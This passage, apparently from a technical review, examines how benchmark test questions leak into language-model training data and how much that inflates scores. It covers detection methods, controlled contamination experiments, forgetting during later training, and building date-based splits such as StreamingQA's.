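None of these differences means much. The largest, on Natural Questions, comes from 52 dirty items, whose average has a standard error of more than 6 points. The search flagged only 1.4% of Natural Questions, but the share with equivalent material in the training corpus is surely higher, because an 11-word match misses rewordings like the one about Max.

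OpenAI's researchers concluded that either their search had overcounted or contamination had little effect. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, GPT-3's score fell by 3 points when they removed the dirty items. The score of a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, fell by a similar amount, so they suspected that the dirty items were simply easier.

### Which matches go with higher scores

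Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, argue that developers have often found little effect from contamination because they used poor matching rules. They compared four rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models whose training text they could search: four of Meta's Llama 1 models and three Pythia models from EleutherAI. Two rules measure how much of an item is covered by all its matches combined, one counting tokens and the other counting runs of tokens. A third also combines matches but tolerates a few substituted tokens. The researchers' own rule counts only the longest match, so an item doesn't look contaminated just because it shares several stock phrases with unrelated pages.

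Each rule gives every item a contamination score from 0 to 1. For each model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues chose the cut-off between clean and dirty that gave the highest value of

z = (S − s_c) / (σ / √N)

where N is the number of clean items and σ is the standard deviation of the item scores. The longest-match rule found a significant gain in 54 of the 91 pairs of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other rules.

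Short runs of matching tokens worked best. Of the lengths tested (8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens), the longer ones missed items on which the models did unusually well in almost every case. Eight tokens are often fewer than eight words. Under one matching rule, 68% of PIQA items had a match at 8 tokens but only 34% at 10. Ignoring runs that appeared only once in the corpus also hid real differences, so a single copy may be enough to matter. Allowing substituted tokens made almost no difference.

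For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Under the longest-match rule, the gain was significant for all seven models on TriviaQA but for only one on Natural Questions. This may be because TriviaQA's questions were already on quiz websites, while those in Natural Questions were typed into a search engine.

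These estimates are probably too high. Trying many cut-offs and keeping the one with the highest z makes differences look larger and more certain than they are. A rule that happened to pick out easy questions would also do well in this comparison, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Results on two mathematics benchmarks provide some evidence against that explanation, since the Llama models gained and the Pythia models did not, although both had many matches. But the Pythia models may have been too weak at mathematics to get even the easy questions right.

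Developers still get different results with different values of n. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested their small language model for contamination using their own method. They report a benefit from contamination only if items with little overlap score significantly below average and items with a lot of overlap score significantly above it. The larger version of their model had a significant benefit on DROP with n = 13 but not with n = 20. At n = 13, it scored 81.1 on the clean items and 82.3 overall, an estimated inflation of 1.2 points. They did not try n = 8, which might have found more.

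### Duplicates in different words

N-gram matching cannot catch a semantic duplicate with entirely different wording, whatever the value of n. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such duplicates in the public training data of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used two coding benchmarks, MBPP (short Python tasks) and CodeForces (competitive programming), and two reasoning benchmarks, MuSR (murder mysteries) and ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles).

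Researchers computed embeddings for all the data used to tune Olmo 3 after pretraining and for a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They compared each test item with every piece of training text by cosine similarity, which for embeddings a and b is a·b / (|a||b|) and equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, they took 100 candidates from each of five training datasets, all from the most similar 0.1%. The language model Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the training item set the same task, set a broader task that included it, or supplied the key insight. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs Flash accepted.

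Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of CodeForces problems. The researchers found none for MuSR. At least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set was in the tuning data word for word, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed.

In a check against 190 hand-labelled pairs, the judge accepted at least 96% of those labelled equivalent or nearly identical. It missed 30.4% of duplicates for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP when the test problem was only a special case of the training problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates.

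Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds because the judge misses some duplicates. But false positives could inflate the figures, because each problem has hundreds of candidates. Even if the judge wrongly accepted only 1% of non-duplicates, a problem with 100 unrelated candidates would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. The second check should remove many of these. The MBPP figure is fairly reliable because the closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of its problems. This was true of only 28% of CodeForces problems, so the 75.9% figure for that benchmark is less certain.

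The researchers then ran published filters on the duplicates they had confirmed. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (shared strings of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (shared runs of 13 words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 (full procedure) | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full procedure) | 0.78% | 0.04% |
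| All the filters tested, together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages make the filters look somewhat worse than they are. Olmo's developers had already filtered the data by matching strings, which had probably removed many of the easy cases before the study began. The definition of a duplicate is also broad. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems were different but were solved by the same algorithm. For example, one MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string, and its "duplicate" asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Few teachers would consider it cheating to practise the second problem before an exam that included the first.

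### What the duplicates did to scores

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how duplicates affect scores by fine-tuning models on duplicates of half a benchmark's items and then testing them on both halves. Training on MuSR duplicates raised Olmo 3's accuracy from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed its accuracy, so similarity of topic alone does not explain the rise.

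They also tried a more realistic rate of duplication. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches to an MBPP problem were duplicates, which gives 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 duplicates of each problem per 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR, using machine-generated duplicates because the corpus had no natural ones. They included four duplicates of each of 125 stories in a set of 10,000 examples, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training data. The table gives accuracy after ten passes through the data.

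| Model | Held-out stories, clean training | Held-out stories, training with duplicates | Gain on held-out stories | Gain on duplicated stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 11.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 9.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 11.4 | 15.3 |

The held-out stories had no duplicates in training, so the gain of 10 to 11 points on them must come from practice at this kind of puzzle. The clean training set had no added murder mysteries. A third set with entirely new mysteries would have shown whether duplicates of test items raise scores any more than ordinary practice does. The extra gain on the duplicated stories, 3 to 6 points, is a better measure of what a model learns from duplicates of a particular item. The Olmo 3 result is also the least reliable of the three, because there was no difference on held-out stories after five passes, and part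 of the later gap came from a fall in the clean model's score.

The gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, a pattern Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization. Olmo 3 did no better on True Detective, another set of mysteries, but its score there was only about 28%, compared with 24% for guessing, so the test could easily have missed an improvement. Qwen3 improved slightly on it. By contrast, training on MBPP duplicates raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped even on ZebraLogic, and one combination of changes lowered the score by more than 8 points.

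For factual questions, the study most clearly implies that string filters will miss paraphrases. The 6.5% figure does not apply to them, because many of the coding pairs shared only an algorithm, whereas most of the repeats that Lewis and colleagues found in Natural Questions differed by a word or two. Gains on held-out items should also be smaller, because learning who voices Max does not help a model answer who wrote *Macbeth*, whereas solving one murder mystery is practice for the next. A duplicate of a factual question should mainly raise the score on that question, apart from some benefit from learning what kind of answer the benchmark requires.

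The definition of a duplicate also needs to change. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item if learning it is enough to solve the test item. This is too broad for factual questions, because any sentence that states the fact would qualify. Singh and colleagues' definition is too narrow. They would count a verbatim copy of the question as contamination, but probably not other text with a similar meaning, such as a reworded quiz page. A judge model for factual benchmarks could instead flag training text that contains the same question in any wording, and ignore text that contains only the answer.

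### When the corpus is secret

Outsiders cannot search a private corpus, but they can search the public web text from which developers draw much of their data. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a compressed index of 46 terabytes of such text and let anyone search it through a website. They cut test items into strings of 50 characters and called an item dirty if at least 80% of its strings appeared in the index. In DCLM-baseline, a large filtered collection of web pages, they found that 27.7% of sampled items from MMLU (a widely used set of exam questions) and 32.6% of those from ARC-Challenge (school science questions) were dirty.

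Most of these matches included the answer. For 82.6% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline, the question and correct answer both appeared in the benchmark's own format. In a web crawl from early 2025, this was true of 58% of dirty items, and another 30% appeared without the answer. Questions from newer benchmarks had also begun to appear. None of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was dirty in DCLM-baseline, but three were in the 2025 crawl. The 40.1% that Xu and colleagues report for SQuAD should be read with the same caution as GPT-3's figures, because they searched for SQuAD's passages, not its questions.

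This kind of search shows what a developer could have trained on, but the actual training data depends on which pages the developer collected and what it filtered out. The method also works poorly for short questions. The question about Max has only 36 characters, so it can't contain a 50-character string to search for. Neither Natural Questions nor TriviaQA was among the 24 benchmarks in the study.

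Outsiders can also question the model itself. Zhang and colleagues describe several ways to do this:

- Give the model the name of a dataset and the beginning of an item, and see whether it completes the item word for word.
- Look at the probabilities the model assigns to an item's least likely words, since unfamiliar text should contain more words that surprise it.
- Compare the probability of the test items in their published order with that of shuffled orders. A model that never saw the file has no reason to prefer the published order.
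- Ask for the benchmark's canary string, a unique marker that some designers put in their files so that developers can filter them out.

All of these methods work better for copied files than for occasional paraphrases. Some need many copies in the training data before they detect anything, and a developer could tune its model not to reveal what it has memorised. Copies of the questions on other sites may lack the canary string, and a model could learn the string from a page that only discusses it.

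### Whether developers publish overlap figures

Zhang and colleagues want developers to publish overlap statistics, or the training data itself, whenever they report results on public test sets. They compare this to publishing a confidence interval with a statistic. Developers could choose how to measure overlap, as long as they described their method and reported the result for each test set.

Zhang and colleagues checked the main models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024, and found that only nine met this standard. Four had open training data, and five had published an analysis of the overlap or filtered it out in advance. Three of the nine qualified only after the researchers contacted their developers. The researchers also tried to get developers to adopt a shared procedure, so that figures for different models would be comparable. A few were interested, including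 Meta, Cohere and Writer, but most had little incentive to take part.

Later evidence suggests that large developers have not improved much. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates major developers out of 100, lists the reporting of train-test overlap among the industry's weak points. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this does not necessarily mean that companies became that much more secretive. The 2025 edition had stricter criteria and rated four companies for the first time, two of which got only 14 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

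Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed what developers disclosed about removing test material for nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the developers named was a form of string matching, except for a semantic method that Google mentioned for Gemini 2.5 but did not describe. Where developers gave a length for the matching text, it was 10 to 20 words or tokens. For newer releases, they often referred readers to older documents or did not mention the subject.

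Some developers of small models do publish the details. The HRM-Text test is one example, and another is *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), which gives the exact rule for filtering a 135-million-parameter model's training data. The filter rejected a training example if it shared a 13-word run with a test item and the longest sequence of tokens common to both was at least 60% of the length. It removed 23 examples from the last stage of training data, 11 of them linked to ARC-Challenge. The report calls the filter an engineering control and says it does not prove that no contamination remains.

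## Measuring the inflation by putting test questions into training on purpose

To measure how much training on test questions raises a model's score, some researchers train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes test questions, then score both on the same questions. Finding a test question in the training data does not show how much it raised the score, and a model may do better on such questions than on the rest of the test set because they are easier.

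Everything else about the two runs has to match. If one model gets the test questions on top of its normal data, for example, it also trains for longer. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes a design that avoids this. Two copies of Pythia-160m, a small open model, train for another 400 steps on the same number of tokens, but one copy has 200 SQuAD items mixed into its text. A further 200 SQuAD items stay out of both runs, which makes it possible to separate memorisation from practice:

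memorisation = (E₁ − E₀) − (H₁ − H₀)

E is the score on the exposed questions and H is the score on the held-out ones. The subscript 1 marks the model trained on test questions, and 0 marks the clean model. E₁ − E₀ is the whole gain on the exposed questions. H₁ − H₀ is the gain from practice, which should also help with new questions of the same kind. Subtracting the second gain from the first leaves the gain from having seen the exposed questions themselves.

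Researchers can save compute by training only one model. If they choose the exposed questions at random, a clean model should do about equally well on both groups, so E₀ and H₀ cancel and memorisation is E₁ − H₁.

### Exposure on SQuAD

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, ran a controlled experiment on SQuAD with GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019. They divided SQuAD items into three equal sets, one for fine-tuning, one for testing and one as a control. The baseline model, fine-tuned on the first set, had an exact-match score of 41.8. A model fine-tuned on the test set instead scored 55.7. Both models were fine-tuned on the same number of SQuAD items, so the 14-point difference is a fair estimate of how much fine-tuning on the test questions raises the score.

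They also imitated contamination of the pretraining text. Before the usual fine-tuning, they trained the model further on the test items mixed with 10,000 samples of web text. They tried six versions of the items and repeated each run with the control items in the same form.

| Form of the items | Exact match with test items | Exact match with control items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | About 53.5 | 52.44 | About 1 |
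| Exact copies scattered through the web text | 52.76 | 51.90 | 0.86 |
| Passage with extra sentences | 53.58 | 52.94 | 0.64 |
| Answers by GPT-3.5 in place of the reference answers | 52.72 | 50.63 | 2.09 |
| Multiple choice, with three wrong answers added | 48.08 | 51.30 | −3.22 |
| Question and answer without the passage | 38.77 | 44.62 | −5.85 |

Exact copies raised the score by nearly 12 points over the baseline, but control items raised it by almost 11, so most of the gain came from practice. Scores in each setting varied by about 0.9 points from run to run, so the differences in the first three rows could easily be due to chance.

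Palavalli and colleagues are more worried by the GPT-3.5 answers, since string filters would often miss such altered copies. But the 2-point gain is hard to interpret, because GPT-3.5's answers matched the reference only 75% of the time and there is no obvious reason why they should help more than exact copies. The negative results are also puzzling. The different format doesn't explain them, since the control items had the same format and did better. A 2-point gain is weak evidence when the same comparison can produce an unexplained 6-point loss.

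Exposure mattered more on the Children's Book Test, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages from children's books. Training on control items raised the score from a baseline of 19.4 to 44.2, while training on exact copies of the test items raised it to 52.1. The difference between the two, about 8 points, is the effect of exposure.

In both tests the model has the passage in front of it. A closed-book system would probably gain more from having seen the question.

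### Choosing an answer and writing one out

The number of copies needed to raise a score depends on the kind of answer. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, used the cheaper design with seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They removed near-duplicate questions, scattered copies of some of the remaining questions through the training text, held out 10,000 others, and trained models from scratch. The models in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount the "Chinchilla" rule recommends for the best model on a fixed computing budget.

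| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Training on four copies of each test question added 6 points to the smallest model's accuracy and nearly 16 to the largest's. With 144 copies, even the smallest model answered almost every question correctly.

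It takes more copies of a test set to raise a model's score when the model has to write out a long answer. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set. The copies replaced ordinary web text, so the total amount of training stayed the same. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of models trained with none. At about 100 copies, scores rose sharply, and the most contaminated models solved nearly all the problems.

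These gains came entirely from memorization. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to roughly zero, the level of the clean models.

A hundred copies of the test set is a lot of data for models this small. At about 1.4 million tokens each, the copies make up 2% of the largest model's training data and about 21% of the smallest's. A developer would be unlikely to include that much of one benchmark by accident. The threshold may well be lower for bigger models, which memorise more from each copy.

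A single copy lowered the model's loss on the test set but did not affect its score. The lower loss means that the model assigned higher probability to the correct solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that one copy brought the loss below what unlimited training on clean data could achieve, but that limit is an extrapolation from five small models and deserves little weight. The drop in loss still matters because a test based on probabilities could detect exposure that had not changed any answers.

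Long answers are harder to recite because the model can go wrong at every token. If L₁ is the loss on the first token, L₂ the loss on the second, and so on, the probability of reproducing a memorised solution of T tokens is about

P(T) = exp(−(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T))

With a constant loss of 0.01 per token, the model would reproduce a five-token answer 95% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In practice, the loss usually fell as a solution went on, roughly as c + A/t^α at token t. In the heavily contaminated models, c was close to zero and α was above 1, so the total loss over the solution stopped growing and the models could recite solutions of any length.

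The formula applies when a model samples each token according to its probability, that is, at a temperature of 1. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so small probabilities on wrong tokens don't lower its score. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on few copies of the test questions, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

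Answers in Natural Questions and TriviaQA are only a few tokens long, so their length does little to prevent memorisation. The number of copies a model needs to memorise one is probably closer to the number for multiple-choice questions than to the hundred for MATH, though neither experiment tested this.

### Exposure at the end of training

Far fewer copies of the test questions are needed to inflate a score if the model sees them at the end of training. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on worked solutions by a stronger model. They tested it on six benchmarks, five in mathematics and one in science. Its average score was 42.5 after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3 after fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the six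 benchmarks.

Some of that 10.8-point gain may come from practice, as with the control items in SQuAD. The same model scored even higher, 61.2, when trained on 1.2 million clean examples, so a higher score is not in itself a sign of contamination.

In a related comparison, Wang and colleagues exposed the model to only half of each benchmark's questions, and it averaged 47.2, compared with 38.4 for a clean model. They then gave both models a short course of reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) on clean problems. The contaminated model then scored 45.6 and the clean one 40.5, so the gap shrank from 8.8 points to about 5. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap shrank only from 7.4 to 6.3.

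Wording also affects the inflation, at least after many passes through the data. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B for ten passes on data that included murder mysteries from the test. The model then scored 99.2% on stories it had seen verbatim and 73.6% on those it had seen reworded.

### How much later training removes

Pretraining usually continues long after a given test question appears in the data. Bordt and colleagues found that this further training can remove most or all of the gain from seeing the question. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, mixed test questions into the next 20, and then continued with clean text. After 100 more tokens per parameter, the model did no better on the exposed questions than on held-out ones, even when the exposed questions had appeared 144 times.

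The advantage disappeared only when the clean text was new. When the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stopped before the advantage was gone. Test questions that appeared mostly early in training had the smallest effect, those concentrated near the end had a larger one, and those spread evenly throughout had the largest.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the test as one of ten experiments in a single training run, to avoid doing ten separate runs. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens, or about 140 per parameter. The next table compares results for the same dose, four copies of each question.

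| Model | When the copies appeared | Training before the test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion parameters | Throughout | 20 tokens per parameter | 15.6 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Throughout | 140 tokens per parameter | About 1 |
| OLMo-7B | Partway through | None after the copies | 17 |
| OLMo-7B | Partway through | 25,000 more steps, on clean text | About 2 |

Bordt and colleagues used a version of OLMo-7B, an open model, from partway through its original training. It lost 87% of its gain from the added test questions within 13% of the remaining training. On two of the four benchmarks, no significant difference remained.

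The effect of contamination lasts longer when training includes more copies of the test questions. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 144 copies spread through training still raised scores by 19 points at the end. Bordt and Pawelczyk also inserted some questions only early on, then trained on 100 clean tokens per parameter. The effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant, whereas the earlier study had found no difference left at that point. Four copies also had a significant effect, although the numbers of copies in between had no significant effect. The researchers suspect that the four-copy group contained easier questions. This is a weakness of the one-model design, and it makes small differences hard to trust. When they trained models of other sizes, the effect of contamination again grew with the number of parameters.

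Weight decay helps to explain the forgetting. At every step, this standard part of training shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly, so the direct contribution of an earlier update shrinks too. After T steps with learning rate γ and weight decay λ, the fraction left is about

w = (1 − γλ)^T

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the remaining contribution, and about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In the small model, forgetting was faster than this formula implies and occurred even without weight decay. Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate that, by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B, a much larger model from Meta, had probably forgotten the first 10%.

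These estimates have two limitations. Test questions copied across the web can appear anywhere in training, and for Llama 3 405B the calculation gives no assurance about the other 90% of the data. A training update can also influence later updates, so it can still affect the model after its direct contribution has gone.

### An advantage that comes back

A model that seems to have forgotten the test questions may still benefit from them later. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining four models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. They put five copies of two test sets, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (Python programming), into the first 2 billion tokens. Scores rose at once and then fell back, and by the end the contaminated models had no consistent advantage over clean ones.

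The researchers then trained both kinds of model on the benchmarks' training sets, which contained no test items. They used supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates worked solutions, on some models and reinforcement learning on others. The gap reopened in nearly every case, usually to between 2 and 4 points.

Each of these gaps is weak evidence by itself. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the method Kocyigit and Yildirim used gives a margin of error of almost 4 points on the difference between two models, and the method doesn't account for variation between training runs. But nearly all the gaps favoured the contaminated models, which would not often happen by chance. If the result holds up, a developer who checks for inflation only at the end of pretraining could miss some of it.

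After fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the contaminated benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on similar tests they had not seen, so part of that gain was real improvement.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's training set lowered the test-set loss for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set in pretraining, but raised it for models that had seen more, apparently because they forgot solutions they had memorised. Their models were much smaller and had learned the test set while being pretrained from scratch, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

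### From an experiment to a published score

None of these results can be used to correct a particular published score. Four copies of a question added between 1 and 17 points, depending on the model and on how much training followed. Outsiders rarely know how many copies of a question were in a commercial model's training data, how they were worded, or when in training they appeared. The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models memorise more from each copy, but they also answer more questions correctly without having trained on them, so memorisation has less to add.

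A developer who knows which test items were in the training data can at least set an upper limit on the inflation. If a fraction d of the items was exposed and the model scores s on them, exposure added at most d × s points to the total score, not counting any gain through practice. OpenAI's search flagged 17.4% of the TriviaQA items, and GPT-3 scored 70.8 on those, so the matches it found added at most 12.3 points. The true figure could be as low as zero, and the limit excludes any paraphrases the search missed.

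For factual questions, the clean model should also have read the fact somewhere, or the comparison would count ordinary knowledge as inflation.

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) provides material that would suit such an experiment. The researchers had GPT-4o invent events, describe them in news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents, and write questions about them. For their tests, they kept only questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the documents. Models trained on the documents got better at answering the questions, and varied documents helped more than bare lists of the same facts. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from learning the style of the invented material.

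To measure contamination with this material, researchers could train one model on the documents and another on the documents plus the test questions. Because the events are invented, no earlier training data could contain the answers, so comparing the two models' scores would give a clean estimate of the inflation in that experiment. Applying the estimate to a finished commercial model would still require guessing how often, and when, the test questions appeared in its training. Outsiders usually have to rely on indirect evidence for commercial models, such as a drop in scores on questions from after the training cutoff.

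## Building a chronological split

Benchmark builders split data by date to keep repeats out of the test set, instead of estimating afterwards how much the repeats added to a score. They choose which kind of date to use, set a cutoff, and apply it to everything the system learns from or searches. They still have to check for paraphrases on opposite sides of the cutoff, because some questions recur year after year.

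### Question date or knowledge date

*StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský et al., 2022) introduced a dataset of questions about the news, each with a question date and a knowledge date. One question, dated 28 April 2020, asks which soft drinks company sponsored the racing driver Mark Webber's team in 2010. The answer, Red Bull, is in an article published in March 2010. Another, dated 30 May 2020, asks what Donald Trump called his plan to speed up a COVID-19 vaccine. The answer, Operation Warp Speed, is in an article published 11 days before the question date. If the boundary is the end of 2019, splitting by question date puts both questions in the test set, but splitting by knowledge date puts only the vaccine question there.

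The question date is enough for estimating how well a system will serve its users next year, since they will ask about old facts as well as new ones. To test a system on facts it cannot have met in training, builders need the knowledge date too. A late knowledge date usually implies a late question date, but people sometimes ask before there is an answer, as when they search for the date of the Oscar nominations before the Academy has announced it. The safest rule therefore uses both dates. For a boundary T:

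d(x) ≤ T for every item x in the training data

d_q > T and d_k > T for every test question

Here d(x) is the date of a training item, d_q is the question date and d_k is the knowledge date.

Knowledge dates are hard to establish. Liška and colleagues used the publication date of the article behind each question, but a new article can repeat an old fact. One of their questions asks for the name of the Greek prime minister's residence, which was publicly available long before 2020. Builders can catch many such cases by searching documents from before the boundary for the answer together with the names in the question. If one of these documents answers the question, the question's true knowledge date is also before the boundary.

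### Fixing the boundary and applying it everywhere

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) applied one cutoff date to both pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs for coding competitions, on a snapshot of GitHub taken on 14 July 2021, and fine-tuned it only on competition problems released by that day. Problems from the next ten weeks or so became the development set, and later ones became the test set. The researchers could therefore choose settings without learning anything from the test period.

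A late boundary leaves few test items. Li and colleagues had 13,328 training problems but only 117 for development and 165 for testing. With 165 problems, a score of 30% has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. An earlier boundary would have given them a larger test set, but they would have had to drop recent problems from training and find an older copy of GitHub.

The date boundary applies to every trained part of a system. Liška and colleagues trained one language model from scratch on dated articles, but other parts of their systems came from T5 and BERT, which Google had already trained. Both were released in 2019 or earlier, so neither could have been trained on text from 2020. A model's release date is a safer limit than the training cutoff its developer states, because stated cutoffs are sometimes wrong, while a model that is not updated after release cannot have learned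 from later text. Worked examples in a prompt need the same date limit as training questions, because a model can copy answers from them.

The documents an open-book system searches need a different limit. If they stop at the boundary, the system has no way to find the answers to later questions. If they have no limit at all, it may find articles from after the question was asked, or even a web page that reproduces the test set. For the questions asked in a period from t_s to t_e, Liška and colleagues allowed these documents:

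C = {c : d_c ≤ t_e}

where d_c is the date of document c. Their periods are the quarters of 2020, so a system can answer a question from January using an article from March. A stricter version would replace t_e with the question's own date.

The cutoff date for a system's documents has a large effect on its scores. On questions about recent news, Fusion-in-Decoder had an F1 of 57 when its documents ran to the end of the quarter the questions covered, and 34 when they stopped a quarter earlier. (F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the reference answer.) Anyone comparing two open-book systems on later questions therefore has to give them the same documents.

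### Removing the paraphrases that are left

To find test questions that paraphrase training questions, builders can retrieve candidate pairs by embedding similarity and by shared answers, the method Lewis and colleagues used. Each method finds some pairs that the other misses. People or a language model then judge which pairs are paraphrases.

Mahapatra, Blagojevic and colleagues (2021), in *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks*, used embeddings to compare all the ELI5 questions across the training, development and test sets. They found considerable overlap, though less than the 81% that Krishna and colleagues had reported. They found much less in a new version of ELI5, released by the dataset's original builders, which leaves out most paraphrases above a similarity threshold. But they measured this with embeddings too, so the new version could still contain paraphrases that embeddings fail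 to match.

When a training question matches a test question, it is usually better to delete the training question. The training set is larger, and deleting test questions would make the test less representative of what people ask. If the copy is in the pretraining text of a finished model, the benchmark's builders can only delete the test question. Pairs with the same wording but different answers can stay, because a system that repeats the training answer will get the test question wrong.

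### Which duplicates a date removes

Natural Questions can't be split by date because it has no question dates. The table below shows what would happen to two of its repeated pairs if it had them. The dates in the second column are invented, and the boundary is 30 June 2018.

| Question in Natural Questions | Supposed question date | Knowledge date | Split by question date | Rule with both dates |
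|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will the 2018 Oscar nominations be announced (one word order) | 10 January 2018 | By January 2018 | Training | Training |
| The same question in another word order | 19 January 2018 | By January 2018 | Training | Training |
| Who does Max's voice in *A Goofy Movie* | 4 March 2018 | 1995 | Training | Training |
| Who plays Max's voice in *A Goofy Movie* | 12 September 2018 | 1995 | Test | Not allowed in the test set |

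People ask about the 2018 nominations in the weeks before they come out, so both versions almost certainly fall on the same side of a split by date. Suppose the two searches happen at random times within the same 30 days, which could fall anywhere in a three-year collection. The searches are then 10 days apart on average, and the chance that the boundary falls between them is about 10 in 1,095, or 0.9%. A random split that sends 80% of questions to training would have a 32% chance of separating them (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

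The Max question is a recurring question, since someone may ask about the cast of a 1995 film at any time. If people ask it at a steady rate, each version has an 80% chance of falling in the first 80% of the period, regardless of when the other was asked. The two versions therefore fall on opposite sides of the boundary 32% of the time, as often as in a random 80/20 split.

Splitting by question date removes duplicates that cluster around an event, such as a match, an election or a new series. It removes almost none about lasting topics, such as old films, capital cities or scientific instruments. Several of the repeats that Lewis and colleagues found are about lasting topics, including the hygrometer, the conquest of the Incas and the Turkish currency. Splitting Natural Questions by question date would therefore probably leave many of its repeats in place.

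Requiring a later knowledge date as well would exclude the Max question from the test set, but it would also exclude every other question about an established fact, including those that nobody had asked before. The benchmark would then test knowledge of recent events. Builders who want to test older knowledge have to allow early knowledge dates and rely on paraphrase removal.

A question about when the Oscar nominations are announced is harmless when repeated the next year. The Academy announced them on 23 January in 2018 and on 22 January in 2019, so a system that had memorised the 2018 answer would be wrong by a day. The risk is greater when the answer stays the same, as when people ask each year who presents a long-running programme. The wording and the answer both match the earlier question, but a builder who took the knowledge date from this year's article would still put the question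 in the test set.

### StreamingQA's split between 2019 and 2020

StreamingQA is based on about 11 million English news articles from 2007 to 2020. Its 99,402 training questions and 9,939 development questions are dated from 2007 to 2019, and its test questions are all dated 2020.

A large language model wrote all the training questions. For each one, Liška and colleagues gave it an article and an answer taken from that article. They discarded a question if it contained its own answer, if the model could not answer it from the article, or if the top ten Google results did not include the answer. The model also wrote 27,620 of the test questions. People wrote the other 8,758 after reading an article and being told what date to imagine asking on. The question dates were therefore assigned rather than taken from real searches.

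About half the test questions are "recent", meaning they are based on an article published in the roughly 30 days before the question date. The "past" questions can be based on articles from any time since 2007.

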